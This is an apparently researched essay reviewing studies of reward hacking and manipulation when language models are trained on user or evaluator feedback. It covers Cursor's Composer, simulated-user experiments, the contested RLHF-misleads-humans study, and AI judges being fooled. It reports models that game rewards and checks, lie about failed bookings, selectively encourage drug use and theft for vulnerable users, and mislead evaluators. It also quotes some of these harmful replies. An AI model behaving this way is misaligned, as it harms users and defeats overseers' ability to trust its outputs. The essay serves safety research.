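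Unlike the broken calls, these questions stayed in the log, but they could still distort a measure based on edits. If Composer edits code for only the 70 easy tasks in the example and asks questions about the rest, and users keep every successful edit, then they keep 90% of its edits instead of 69%. Cursor's A/B test used a measure of this kind, but Jackson and colleagues do not say whether it counted kept edits per edit or per request. Only the per-request rate would show that users were getting less work done.

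### Do real users expose reward hacks?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, because any step between collecting the data and calculating the reward can contain a flaw. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark contradicts that score. Real users want to get their work done and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report" that Cursor can use to improve its training.

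This argument works well for failures that users notice and dislike. If Composer edits the wrong file, the developer will probably undo the change or complain, usually within an hour, and a corrected version can follow the same day. Few other products get such quick and well-informed feedback.

Cursor's two examples support the argument less well. Users may have been annoyed by the broken calls, but Cursor had thrown those examples away, so the annoyance could not lower the reward. Jackson and colleagues do not say how they discovered this hack. They caught the clarifying questions "through monitoring", and they publish a chart of Composer's editing rate over time. In their account, neither discovery began with a user's complaint. Cursor is also the only source for both incidents and can report only the hacks it found.

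Engineers can also find evidence of reward hacking in simulations. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes hacks by a later Cursor model in artificial tasks where it had to rebuild deleted features. In one case, the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a programming interface. Cursor found these hacks without any users, through monitoring tools that use AI agents. In both simulated tasks and training on real users, somebody had to look at how the model earned its reward.

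Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward captures what users want, a model that earns a higher reward is better by definition. Schaul makes a similar claim about human preferences, and both claims hold only for what users can judge.

### Flaws in code that users accept

Developers can run code, so they can judge it better than the tenant could judge the advice about her lease. But code that runs perfectly can still be unsafe. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading AI models on 450 tasks built from 150 real security vulnerabilities. The instructions described what the software should do without mentioning security. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it.

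The models produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but even the best produced working, secure code on only 25.1%. In one task, the model Kimi K3 rebuilt a feature for importing files. It wrote 33 checks of its own, and its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests. The code failed all four security tests because it would create any kind of object named in an uploaded file. Two other models used a safer way to read the files and passed all the tests.

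A developer who tried both versions with ordinary files would see no difference, so a reward based on the developer's reaction would not favour the safe one. If the safe version rejected a few files the developer wanted to import, it might receive a lower reward. Adding a one-sentence request for secure code raised the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's code that both worked and was secure from 24.7% to 46.2%, which suggests that some of these flaws were avoidable.

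These rates do not apply to ordinary programming, because Wu and colleagues chose tasks with a known security trap. Composer was also not among the six models they tested. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) found a smaller problem in real projects. Of 4,505 pull requests (proposed code changes) that AI agents wrote and projects merged, 4.5% needed a verified fix within 30 days. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for people's, with a margin of error from 1.10 to 2.39. The true rates are probably higher, because the method misses later fixes and some other kinds.

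About half of the fixes came after the first week, long after Composer would have received its feedback. Across all the projects, pull requests that later needed a fix had similar review times and numbers of commits (saved sets of changes) to the others. But within a single project, a pull request with ten times as many commits as another had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix. The same agent that wrote the faulty code also wrote about 70% of the fixes. In a loop like Cursor's, the faulty edit and its fix could both count as successes, unless the company was still tracking the first edit when the second replaced it.

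Some faults last much longer. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran automatic code checkers on 302,579 commits by AI tools and found that 22.7% of the issues they could track were still in the latest version of the code. Most were untidy code rather than bugs. But in the popular project Firecrawl, the agent Devin used an undefined variable, which crashes the program whenever that line runs. The maintainer fixed it 42 days later. At one release every five hours, Cursor could deploy about 200 versions of Composer in that time.

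Developers could find more of these flaws by reading the code, but agents write a lot of it. In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-generated code, and 56% said they inspected diffs, which show the lines a change adds or removes.

Whether agents make more mistakes than people is still disputed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that human pull requests were slightly more likely than agents' to contain changes that later caused bugs. It identified bug fixes by keywords such as "fix" and "crash", which can misclassify changes. Cursor's argument does not depend on this comparison, because an agent earns the same reward for an unnoticed flaw whether or not a human programmer would have introduced it.

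### What it means for an edit to last

Whether an edit stays in the code seems to be a better signal than a thumbs-up, because developers have a practical reason to remove bad code. If Cursor tracked edits for months, it might also detect some of the later fixes. Jackson and colleagues do not say how long an edit had to last.

Even over months, survival is only a rough guide to code quality. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 648,959 lines of merged code and found that developers did not modify agents' code sooner than human code. Bug fixes made up only 36% of the changes to agents' code, while 38% were improvements and new features. Developers can therefore replace a line because the project is growing, or keep an insecure one because nobody has examined it.

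In a follow-up, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), the same researchers tested how much such findings depend on the method. When they treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses showed that developers modified Devin's code sooner than human code. When they accounted for the tendency of lines in the same project to change together, only three did. Cursor's 2.28% gain could also depend on the method, such as whether the company allowed for one developer accepting or rejecting many edits at once.

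How long code survives can also be a poor measure of its quality. Rahman and colleagues cite *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026), which found that agents' lines of code lasted about as long as humans' lines but had bug-fixing changes at a 49% higher rate. When Rahman and colleagues repeated the analysis on their own data, the bug-fixing result depended on how they classified the changes.

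Other problems build up across a whole project and are hard to trace to one edit. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025 with similar projects that did not. Developers added three to five times as much code in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and both increases lasted. The study predates Cursor's live training of Composer, so it doesn't show whether that training helps or harms. But it describes problems that developers would hardly notice within an hour of accepting an edit.

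### Longer tasks

Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours in the background, with users returning only occasionally. They think feedback will become rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. This should help catch problems that are obvious in the result, such as a missing feature. But a user who returns to several hours of work has more code to review, and may check only whether it runs.

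A single judgement of a long task also gives little information about the individual steps. Cursor reports that one failed tool call among hundreds has very little effect on the final reward. For Composer 2.5, it therefore added a method that targets specific mistakes. Where a mistake occurs, the training system inserts a short hint, such as a list of available tools, and trains the model to respond without the hint as it would with it. This can correct errors that users never see, but only if Cursor has already identified them.

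## An experiment with simulated users, a few of them easy to manipulate

OpenAI, Meta and Cursor could count their users' reactions but could not tell from the counts which users a reply had served badly. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by training chatbots on simulated users and deciding in advance which users would reward harmful replies. The chatbots were small and are now old, but the experiment shows how a system can treat most people well and a few very badly while its average rating rises.

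### Training on simulated ratings

The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already received safety training. Another language model wrote about 130,000 opening situations, enough that the chatbot never saw the same one twice. In each round the chatbot replied to a sample of them, and a language model playing the user rated the replies from 1 to 10. Real users rate few replies, so the researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and ignored the rest.

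They then trained the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which makes replies with a thumbs-up more likely and replies with a thumbs-down less likely. It doesn't need two replies to the same request, as training a reward model usually does. The new version held the next round of conversations, and the process repeated.

The chatbot explored new behaviour only through random variation in its replies. A safety-trained model seldom encourages theft by chance, so the researchers were surprised that harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. They suggest that the method is good at picking up small differences, so a reply that is slightly more indulgent than usual and earns a slightly higher rating may be enough to start the shift towards harmful behaviour.

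### Four settings

| Setting | What the simulated user says | What earns a high rating | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Therapy talk** | Describes a harmful urge, such as gambling or stealing | Support for the urge | Encourage it |
| **Booking** | Asks for a flight, hotel, event or restaurant booking, which fails | No mention of the failure | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
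| **Advice on risky actions** | Is unsure whether to try something, such as online bingo | A good experience after taking the risk | Leave out the dangers |
| **Politics** | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards said she was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it to buy more cards. The trained model called her plan clever and told her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice.

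The booking experiment did not depend on gullible users. The booking software always returned an error that the user could not see, and users who were told about it tended to give low ratings. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, to question whether the trip was a good idea, or to keep asking for details as if nothing had happened. Like the tenant with the lease, a customer who believes that the flight is booked will learn the truth only after giving the rating.

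Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the setting about risky actions is less realistic, because the simulation gives users a good experience when they take the risk. But what the model learned there carried over to other tasks. After training only on advice about risky actions, it also lied consistently about bookings.

### Targeting two users in a hundred

In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. This is implausible for therapy, where many people would rather hear a hard truth, so the researchers divided the therapy users into two groups. Before each conversation, the chatbot received notes about the user, like those from ChatGPT's memory feature. In one group, the notes implied that the user was gullible or depended on the chatbot, and the user gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged a harmful urge. In the other, the notes implied that the user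 was independent, and the user did not reward such encouragement. Nobody told the chatbot how the notes related to the ratings.

The researchers then reduced the vulnerable group to 2% of users. The model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice, and the effect showed little sign of weakening as the group shrank.

One model, trained with 10% vulnerable users, received two versions of the same conversation with different notes about the user. In both, a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days asked whether a small dose would help him get through the week. When the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, the model told him to take the drug. When they described him as open to other ways of managing stress, it warned him against the drug and suggested exercise or meditation.

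Some invented ratings show why training favours this behaviour and why an average hardly reveals it:

| | Sound advice for everyone | Harmful advice for everyone | Harmful advice only for the vulnerable 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average rating from the 98%** | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| **Average rating from the 2%** | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| **Average over all users** | 7.90 | 2.14 | 8.02 |

A chatbot that gave everyone harmful advice would fail any A/B test. A version that harms only the easily manipulated users scores 0.12 points higher than the sound one, so a developer would see either no change or a slight improvement. Separate averages for each group would be even more misleading, because the harmed users' ratings rise from 3 to 9. Reading conversations at random is also inefficient, since only about one in 50 would be harmful.

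Training can still pick up the pattern because it uses individual conversations. Suppose a developer collects 1,600 conversations with the sound chatbot and treats the 100 lowest-rated as thumbs-down. The 32 vulnerable users give a 3 while the others give about 8, so 2% of users supply 32% of the negative examples. Training on each of their ratings makes the chatbot less likely to give such users sound advice. A large product would also have plenty of these examples, since 2% of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025 would have been ten million people.

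### Why the benchmarks missed it

Williams and colleagues ran three standard tests on the trained models. The first checks whether a model's answers to quiz questions change when the user offers a guess. The second checks whether the model gives more praise to poems, arguments and mathematical solutions when users say that they like the work or wrote it themselves. The third measures how often the model completes sentences in a toxic way. Even when every user had rewarded harmful replies, the models often scored about the same as before training. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores were no different from before training.

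These tests are external checks, but they never triggered the harmful behaviour because none of the test messages came with notes about a dependent user. A sycophancy test of the kind OpenAI lacked in April 2025 could likewise miss a model that flatters only a few people.

The researchers compare this behaviour to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model, although here ordinary training on ratings created the trigger. Once they knew what it was, they could easily demonstrate it. When asked whether someone should try methamphetamine for the first time, the model strongly advised against it, but it recommended the drug when two added lines described the person as dependent and trusting. A tester who doesn't know the trigger needs conversations like those used in training to find it, and usually only the developer has them.

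### Two attempts to prevent the harm

The researchers first tried mixing standard safety data into every round of training. Even when this made up 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce harm in therapy conversations, though it improved scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests. The safety data probably resembled the test questions more than it resembled conversations with notes about a vulnerable user. A developer who relied on the test scores would have concluded that adding safety data had worked.

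The researchers then had an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. They tried several versions of this filter, including ones that gave the judge a list of principles, asked it to rate harm on a five-point scale, or used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was consistently the best.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead. One user who wanted to fly to Bali had mentioned worrying about monkeys at the temples. After the flight search failed, the model wrote a plan to discuss the monkeys and suggest other dates or destinations. The researchers had told the judge that users couldn't see the error and that hiding it was deceptive, but it still let many such conversations through. This behaviour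 is also harder for users to discover than a false confirmation, which they will eventually notice when they find they have no ticket. A user who has been talked out of a trip may never learn that the search failed.

Filtering failed differently in therapy and politics. The judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned to produce them from the borderline ones that remained. This is probably because the more indulgent replies in those conversations kept getting higher ratings, so training made the model's replies more indulgent, past the point where the judge would have removed them. If so, removing every harmful example may not be enough, because the model can still learn from the acceptable ones that more indulgent replies get higher ratings.

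### Reasoning that justifies the reward

Williams and colleagues had trained the models without written reasoning. Afterwards, they asked a therapy model to reason in a private scratchpad before replying, partly to see whether it would then reject harmful advice, which it almost never did. In its reasoning, the model usually argued that the harmful advice was good for the user, though it sometimes described manipulation openly. In the restaurant owner's case, it wrote that it needed to validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy".

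In the most extreme test, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took methamphetamine, and he had always opposed taking it. The model advised against the drug in only one of 20 attempts. In another attempt, it wrote that the doctors were wrong and it was right. The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL is reinforcement learning), after people's habit of finding arguments for conclusions they already favour.

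These examples are weak evidence about what the model was trying to do. The researchers used an insistent prompt that told it to keep questioning its motives, because its reasoning was otherwise vague. A model's written reasoning also may not reflect how it produces a reply. But the examples do show that asking a model to think before it answers, or to explain itself afterwards, can produce a justification instead of a correction.

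Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, measured this effect more systematically. They trained Llama 3 8B to favour certain behaviour, such as complying with harmful requests, and gave it written rules requiring the opposite. As training went on, the model broke the rules more often and increasingly twisted them to justify doing so. A monitoring model of the same size correctly rejected some answers when it saw them alone, but approved them after reading the reasoning. A more capable monitor made this mistake in at most two of 60 cases.

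### Were the vulnerable users too easy to identify?

The descriptions of gullibility in the notes could have made it obvious whom to exploit, so the researchers removed them and made favourite colour the only difference in the notes. Only users who liked red, rather than blue, rewarded harmful replies. The model learned to target them even faster than before, perhaps because its safety training had made it more careful with people described as gullible.

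In another version, both groups began with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. It did so less accurately, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others. Together these trials show that the model can use almost any difference that predicts ratings, even one unrelated to vulnerability.

However, half of the users in these trials were vulnerable, which makes them much easier to target than when only 2% are. With the invented ratings above, a harmful reply gains six points if the user is vulnerable and loses six if not, so it raises the expected rating only when the user is more likely than not to be vulnerable. If half of all users are vulnerable, a slight hint is enough. If 2% are, the hint has to be more than 49 times as common among vulnerable users as among the rest. A description placed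 in nearly every vulnerable user's notes can be that distinctive, but a turn of phrase probably can't. The 2% result therefore applies best to chatbots that know a lot about each user, for example through a memory feature or a very long conversation, where many weak hints can add up.

### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

A more serious objection is that the researchers built the flawed feedback into the experiment. In the overspending conversations, for example, they told the model playing a vulnerable user that this person would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend. The experiment can show what happens when a chatbot is trained on feedback from such users, but not how common they are.

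Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, not to estimate how often it does. They say their result matters as long as a small minority of real users give such feedback. They add that repeatedly training on real people's feedback in these settings would be very costly and might be unethical. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but only real users' ratings can show how common such feedback is.

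Later research gives more reason for caution about simulated users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites growing evidence that language models playing users are too predictable and cooperative. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that the simulated users gave uniformly more positive feedback. Generous ratings alone would not have changed the therapy results much, because the researchers selected the highest and lowest ratings, however high the ratings were overall. It would matter more if simulated users preferred different replies than real users do.

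*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether such preferences carry over to people. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, were trained to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. False or otherwise harmful content increased in nine of ten comparisons, though often only slightly. With one training method, disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, but in Llama's it fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Real people then compared Llama's sales texts from before and after training, and chose the later version in 520 of 925 cases (56%). The changes that appealed to simulated customers therefore appealed to real ones too. False claims were probably not the reason, since misrepresentation in those texts had risen only from 2.3% to 2.6%.

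### Evidence from newer models

The original experiment also found a significant increase in harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, over three times as many as the main model. Biddulph and Carroll (2026) ran a similar test on a newer model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*. Simulated users asked about delusional ideas, such as whether new streetlights were watching them, and notes on past conversations showed whether each user trusted AI or was sceptical of it. Training rewarded agreement with trusting users and sensible answers to sceptical ones. Some of the trained versions agreed with more than 80% of the trusting users' delusions.

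In those versions, one AI judge found that the written reasoning revealed the improper basis for agreeing only 45% of the time. The researchers estimate that a different judge would have found about 75%. Their experiment confirms that a newer model can learn this kind of targeting, but half of its users were trusting, so it doesn't replicate the 2% result. The two studies also aren't fully independent, because Carroll worked on both.

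Biddulph and Carroll also made the strategy easier to see by leaving the model unchanged and having another AI repeatedly rewrite its instructions to earn more reward. The instructions that produced frequent agreement with delusions usually stated the strategy in plain English, and deleting those passages reduced the behaviour. In most of these runs, the researchers had asked the second AI to look for ways to exploit the reward. Without that request, it found this strategy much less often.

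The most recent models can also use a person's vulnerability when their instructions give them a reason to. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), 15 models played company assistants with a hidden sales goal, such as persuading an airline customer to accept a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund. Fourteen pursued the goal, and 12 used customers' distress or money problems to support it. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, promoted the company's choice in at most 2.1% of its replies, so a capable model need not behave this way. Customers who said they knew little about the subject were slightly less likely to face this kind of pressure than those who said they understood it.

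An instruction caused the behaviour in that experiment, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on user ratings would have the same effect on these models. But it suggests that filtering with AI judges is still difficult. Without special training, the judges that Jiang and colleagues tested averaged at most 62% accuracy at recognising replies that exploited a customer's situation, compared with 50% for guessing.

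## A disputed experiment on misleading human evaluators

The simulated users in the last experiment rewarded harmful replies because the researchers set them up to. People paid to find mistakes should be harder to win over, but training a model on their approval could still make them worse at catching its mistakes, even if they work as carefully as before.

Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes, half obvious and half subtle, and evaluators catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, or 50 in total. Training on their approval mainly punishes obvious mistakes, so suppose it removes 40 of those and none of the subtle ones. Evaluators now catch 14 of the remaining 60. Their false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that they accept as right, has risen from 50% to 77%, even though the model makes fewer mistakes. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make this argument about safety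 research written by AI in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They expect errors in that research to concentrate among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

It would be worse if training turned obvious mistakes into subtle ones instead of removing them. The model would then be wrong as often as before, but evaluators would approve of it more.

### Correctness, approval and reward

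Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with real evaluators. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They distinguish three quantities:

- **Correctness** is whether the output is actually right.
- **Human approval** is whether an evaluator with limited time judges it to be right.
- **The training reward** is an automatic score that imitates human approval.

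Training raises only the reward directly. If the reward model and the evaluators share a weakness, such as trusting confident arguments, the evaluators' approval can rise too while correctness stays the same.

The researchers chose two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a small model, Llama 2 7B, read a passage of around 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the programming task, another small model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

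They trained the reading model with two reward models. The general one had learned from visitors' votes on Arena, and the task-specific one from people's judgements of similar arguments. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded any program that passed the benchmark's two simplest tests. This reward's correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between evaluators.

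Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after training.

| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
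|---|---|---|---|
| **Change in approval** | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| **Evaluators' error rate** | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| **False positive rate** | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely increased in any of the three. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up less accurate than random guessing.

Suppose evaluators judge 100 answers, half of them right, and always approve 70% of the right ones. With a false positive rate of 46%, they also approve 23 wrong answers, so about 60% of the 58 answers they approve are right. With a false positive rate of 70%, they approve 35 wrong answers, so only half of the 70 answers they approve are right. Approval has risen by 12 points, but it no longer helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

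Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model's training, so they had not become lazier. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's. The false positive rate covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so harder questions don't explain its rise. When Wen and colleagues used correctness as the reward, correctness improved and the false positive rate rose much less. This control suggests that the imperfect reward caused the rise, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

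### How wrong outputs got past the evaluators

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version did it more convincingly. On a question about open-access publishing, it supported a wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The trained version also kept its argument consistent, whereas the untrained version sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which evaluators easily noticed.

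The trained programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators struggled to follow it and relied more on their own tests, which incorrect programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

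### The story that the reward model never saw

In *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?* (2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to extend this work, not to challenge it. While rerunning the reading experiment with the general reward model, they noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The original researchers' starting model already answered B in 88.5% of cases. This led them to check the code, where they found two problems.

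The reward model received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right without being able to check it. Someone judging the chatbot's advice to the tenant without seeing the lease would have the same problem.

The code cut each story to about 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length, before showing it to the model in training. The critics asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to settle the questions, and it judged that 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples did not. GPT-4o's judgement deserves some trust because it answered at least 92% of the questions correctly when given the full stories. On most questions, then, the model could only guess and make the guess sound good.

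Chandna and colleagues say that the original paper mentions neither limitation. An appendix table does list the reward model's inputs without the story, but it also omits the story from the trained model's inputs, so a reader could hardly have learned from it what each model was given.

### What happened with the full story

The critics then gave the full story to both models. This required a model that could read longer texts, so they switched to Llama 3.1 8B. They also had it reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions.

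| | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| **Original experiment** | about 52% | about 50% |
| **Corrected experiment** | 49% | 72% |

A separate training curve from the corrected experiment rises from 36% to 70%. In this setting, higher reward was associated with more correct answers, so Chandna and colleagues found no support for the original claim.

The critics also removed the full story again while keeping the new model and instructions. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the story accounts for most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, and that fall is what the critics call reward hacking here. This is hard to reconcile with their summary, which attributes the original reward hacking entirely to the missing information. The information was still missing in this test, so the new model or the new instructions must have helped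 to stop the reward hacking.

The critics' definition is also narrower than the original hypothesis, which requires only that reward and approval rise without a matching gain in correctness. A model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays near chance may well have become more persuasive. Only a study with human evaluators could settle that, and the critics did not repeat the original one.

For the same reason, nobody knows the false positive rate in the corrected experiment. The model was still wrong 28% of the time, and those wrong answers may have become harder to catch. Even so, evaluators would probably have accepted fewer wrong answers overall. If the false positive rate had risen as it did in the original study, they would have accepted about 20 wrong answers in every 100 after training, compared with 24 before, because the model gave far fewer wrong answers.

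### The original researchers' reply

Chandna and colleagues published a reply from the original team alongside their critique. The team says that the reward model's flaws were part of the design. The team withheld the story to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text, and says it never instructed the model to deceive anyone or directly rewarded it for doing so. It calls the work a "model organism", a deliberately built example of a problem. It adds that popular training software often shortens texts and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones.

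The point about busy people is a good one, but it explains only why the reward model wasn't given the story. Shortening the text for the model in training mostly prevents that model from answering correctly, and doesn't imitate a hurried evaluator. The reply also fits poorly with the original paper, which contrasts its "standard, innocuous practices" with earlier studies that had built in misleading behaviour on purpose. The team says it took the idea of withholding the story from earlier research, but the critics point out that the judges in that research had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

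One result in the original paper slightly favours the team. When the reading model was rewarded for correctness itself, it became more accurate, presumably with the same shortened stories, so the missing text did not make all improvement impossible.

### What remains of the finding

The reading experiment is no longer good evidence that ordinary training on annotators' judgements makes models misleading, and its numbers are a poor guide to the size of any such effect. It still shows that a model trained to satisfy a judge that can't see the story can fool people who can, at least when they have only three minutes.

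The critics accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback, and Carroll helped run the experiment with simulated users. Their doubts are about training on feedback from paid annotators, where a competent developer would make sure the judge has the relevant text. Companies can't do this for ordinary users, who, like the tenant, often can't tell whether an answer is right. The blind reward model may therefore resemble user feedback more than the annotator feedback it was meant to represent. The shortened story is harder to defend for either kind of feedback, since the tenant gave the chatbot her whole lease.

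The programming result is less in doubt. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun that experiment, but they found that its code cut off 30–35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged dense code, which was one reason the programs were hard to check. Still, the researchers write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults explained most of the effect.

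It has weaknesses of its own, though. Only ten people evaluated the programs, and while nine of them made more errors after the model was trained, the result barely meets the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.049). The reward also came from a rule the researchers wrote to imitate evaluators, not from a model trained on evaluators' approval. The experiment shows what can happen when a coding model learns to pass the few simple tests that people tend to write. A developer who runs more thorough tests would avoid much of the problem.

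### Newer tests

The obvious next step is to repeat the human study with full stories and a current model. Most newer experiments instead use AI judges, which are much cheaper but can't show how people would react.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) avoids the missing-story problem by using school mathematics, where the question contains everything the judge needs. The judge saw each problem and solution but not the official answer. During training with one judge, the share of a small model's answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Across 12 pairings of model and judge, average accuracy never rose by more than four percentage points. Rewarding correct answers rather than the judge's approval raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points but did not detectably help the smaller one, so the judge's errors can't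 explain every case in which a model failed to improve.

More accurate judges were misled less often. The most accurate one accepted 16% of the smaller model's wrong answers at the start of training and 47% late in training, while the others ended between 76% and 99%. It also accepted a solution from the larger model that was correct until the last line, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

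Adding more judges may not help much. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained models on their own verdicts, also on school mathematics but with their reasoning suppressed. The pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at 20%. A strict panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the resulting errors. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar problem with stronger judges, which reason before scoring. Models trained with them learned to write outputs that fool judges, and these outputs also did well on Arena-Hard, a common benchmark.

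The closest recent evidence from people comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which found that using a reward model to make chatbots more persuasive increased their persuasive effect by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Persuasion was the goal from the start, however, so the study differs from one that asks evaluators to find errors. The trade-off may be avoidable. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that rewarding persuasion alone substantially increased misaligned behaviour, but that combining guidance on strategy, a better starting model and a reward that also covered alignment could improve both behaviour and persuasiveness.

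One possible remedy is to give evaluators an AI assistant, but this can make them worse at catching its errors. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people. With the kinds of assistance they tested, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. Another approach is to train models to debate each other in front of the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that this kept an AI judge reliable throughout training, but it also cites a similar experiment in which the critic model learned to persuade the judge with spurious objections.

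## Users who rate harmful conversations highly

Experiments with simulated users and paid evaluators can show how ratings might come to reward harm, but testing whether they do requires ratings from real users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ratings of Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work. The team first classified about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, most of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then applied the same method to more than 500,000 earlier interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

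### Beliefs, value judgments and actions

Sharma and colleagues consider a conversation disempowering if it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, replaces their value judgments, or leads them to act against their values. Transcripts seldom show what a person's values are or what they did afterwards, so the researchers mostly measured potential, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could have such an effect.

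| What the conversation could distort | Example | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| **Beliefs** | Claude confirms, without caveats, a user's guess that common symptoms mean a rare disease | 1 in 1,300 |
| **Value judgments** | A user keeps asking who is right in a relationship, and Claude calls the partner "toxic" and says to leave | 1 in 2,100 |
| **Actions** | Claude writes every message to a romantic interest, including when to send it, and the user sends them unchanged | 1 in 6,000 |

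A small model first screened out conversations such as routine coding help. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the remaining 110,000 in each category as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe cases were rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 severe cases in the first category. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential in at least one category, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

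These rates are rough. In a test on 50 conversations, the grades matched a human's exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. That is good agreement for such a subjective task, but measuring rare events requires a more accurate classifier. If one in 150 of the harmless conversations that Opus graded were wrongly marked severe for beliefs, these mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the severe cases in that category. A test on 50 conversations could not rule out an error that rare. The first screening also dropped about 12% of the conversations that the full method would have graded moderate or severe, which lowers the rates.

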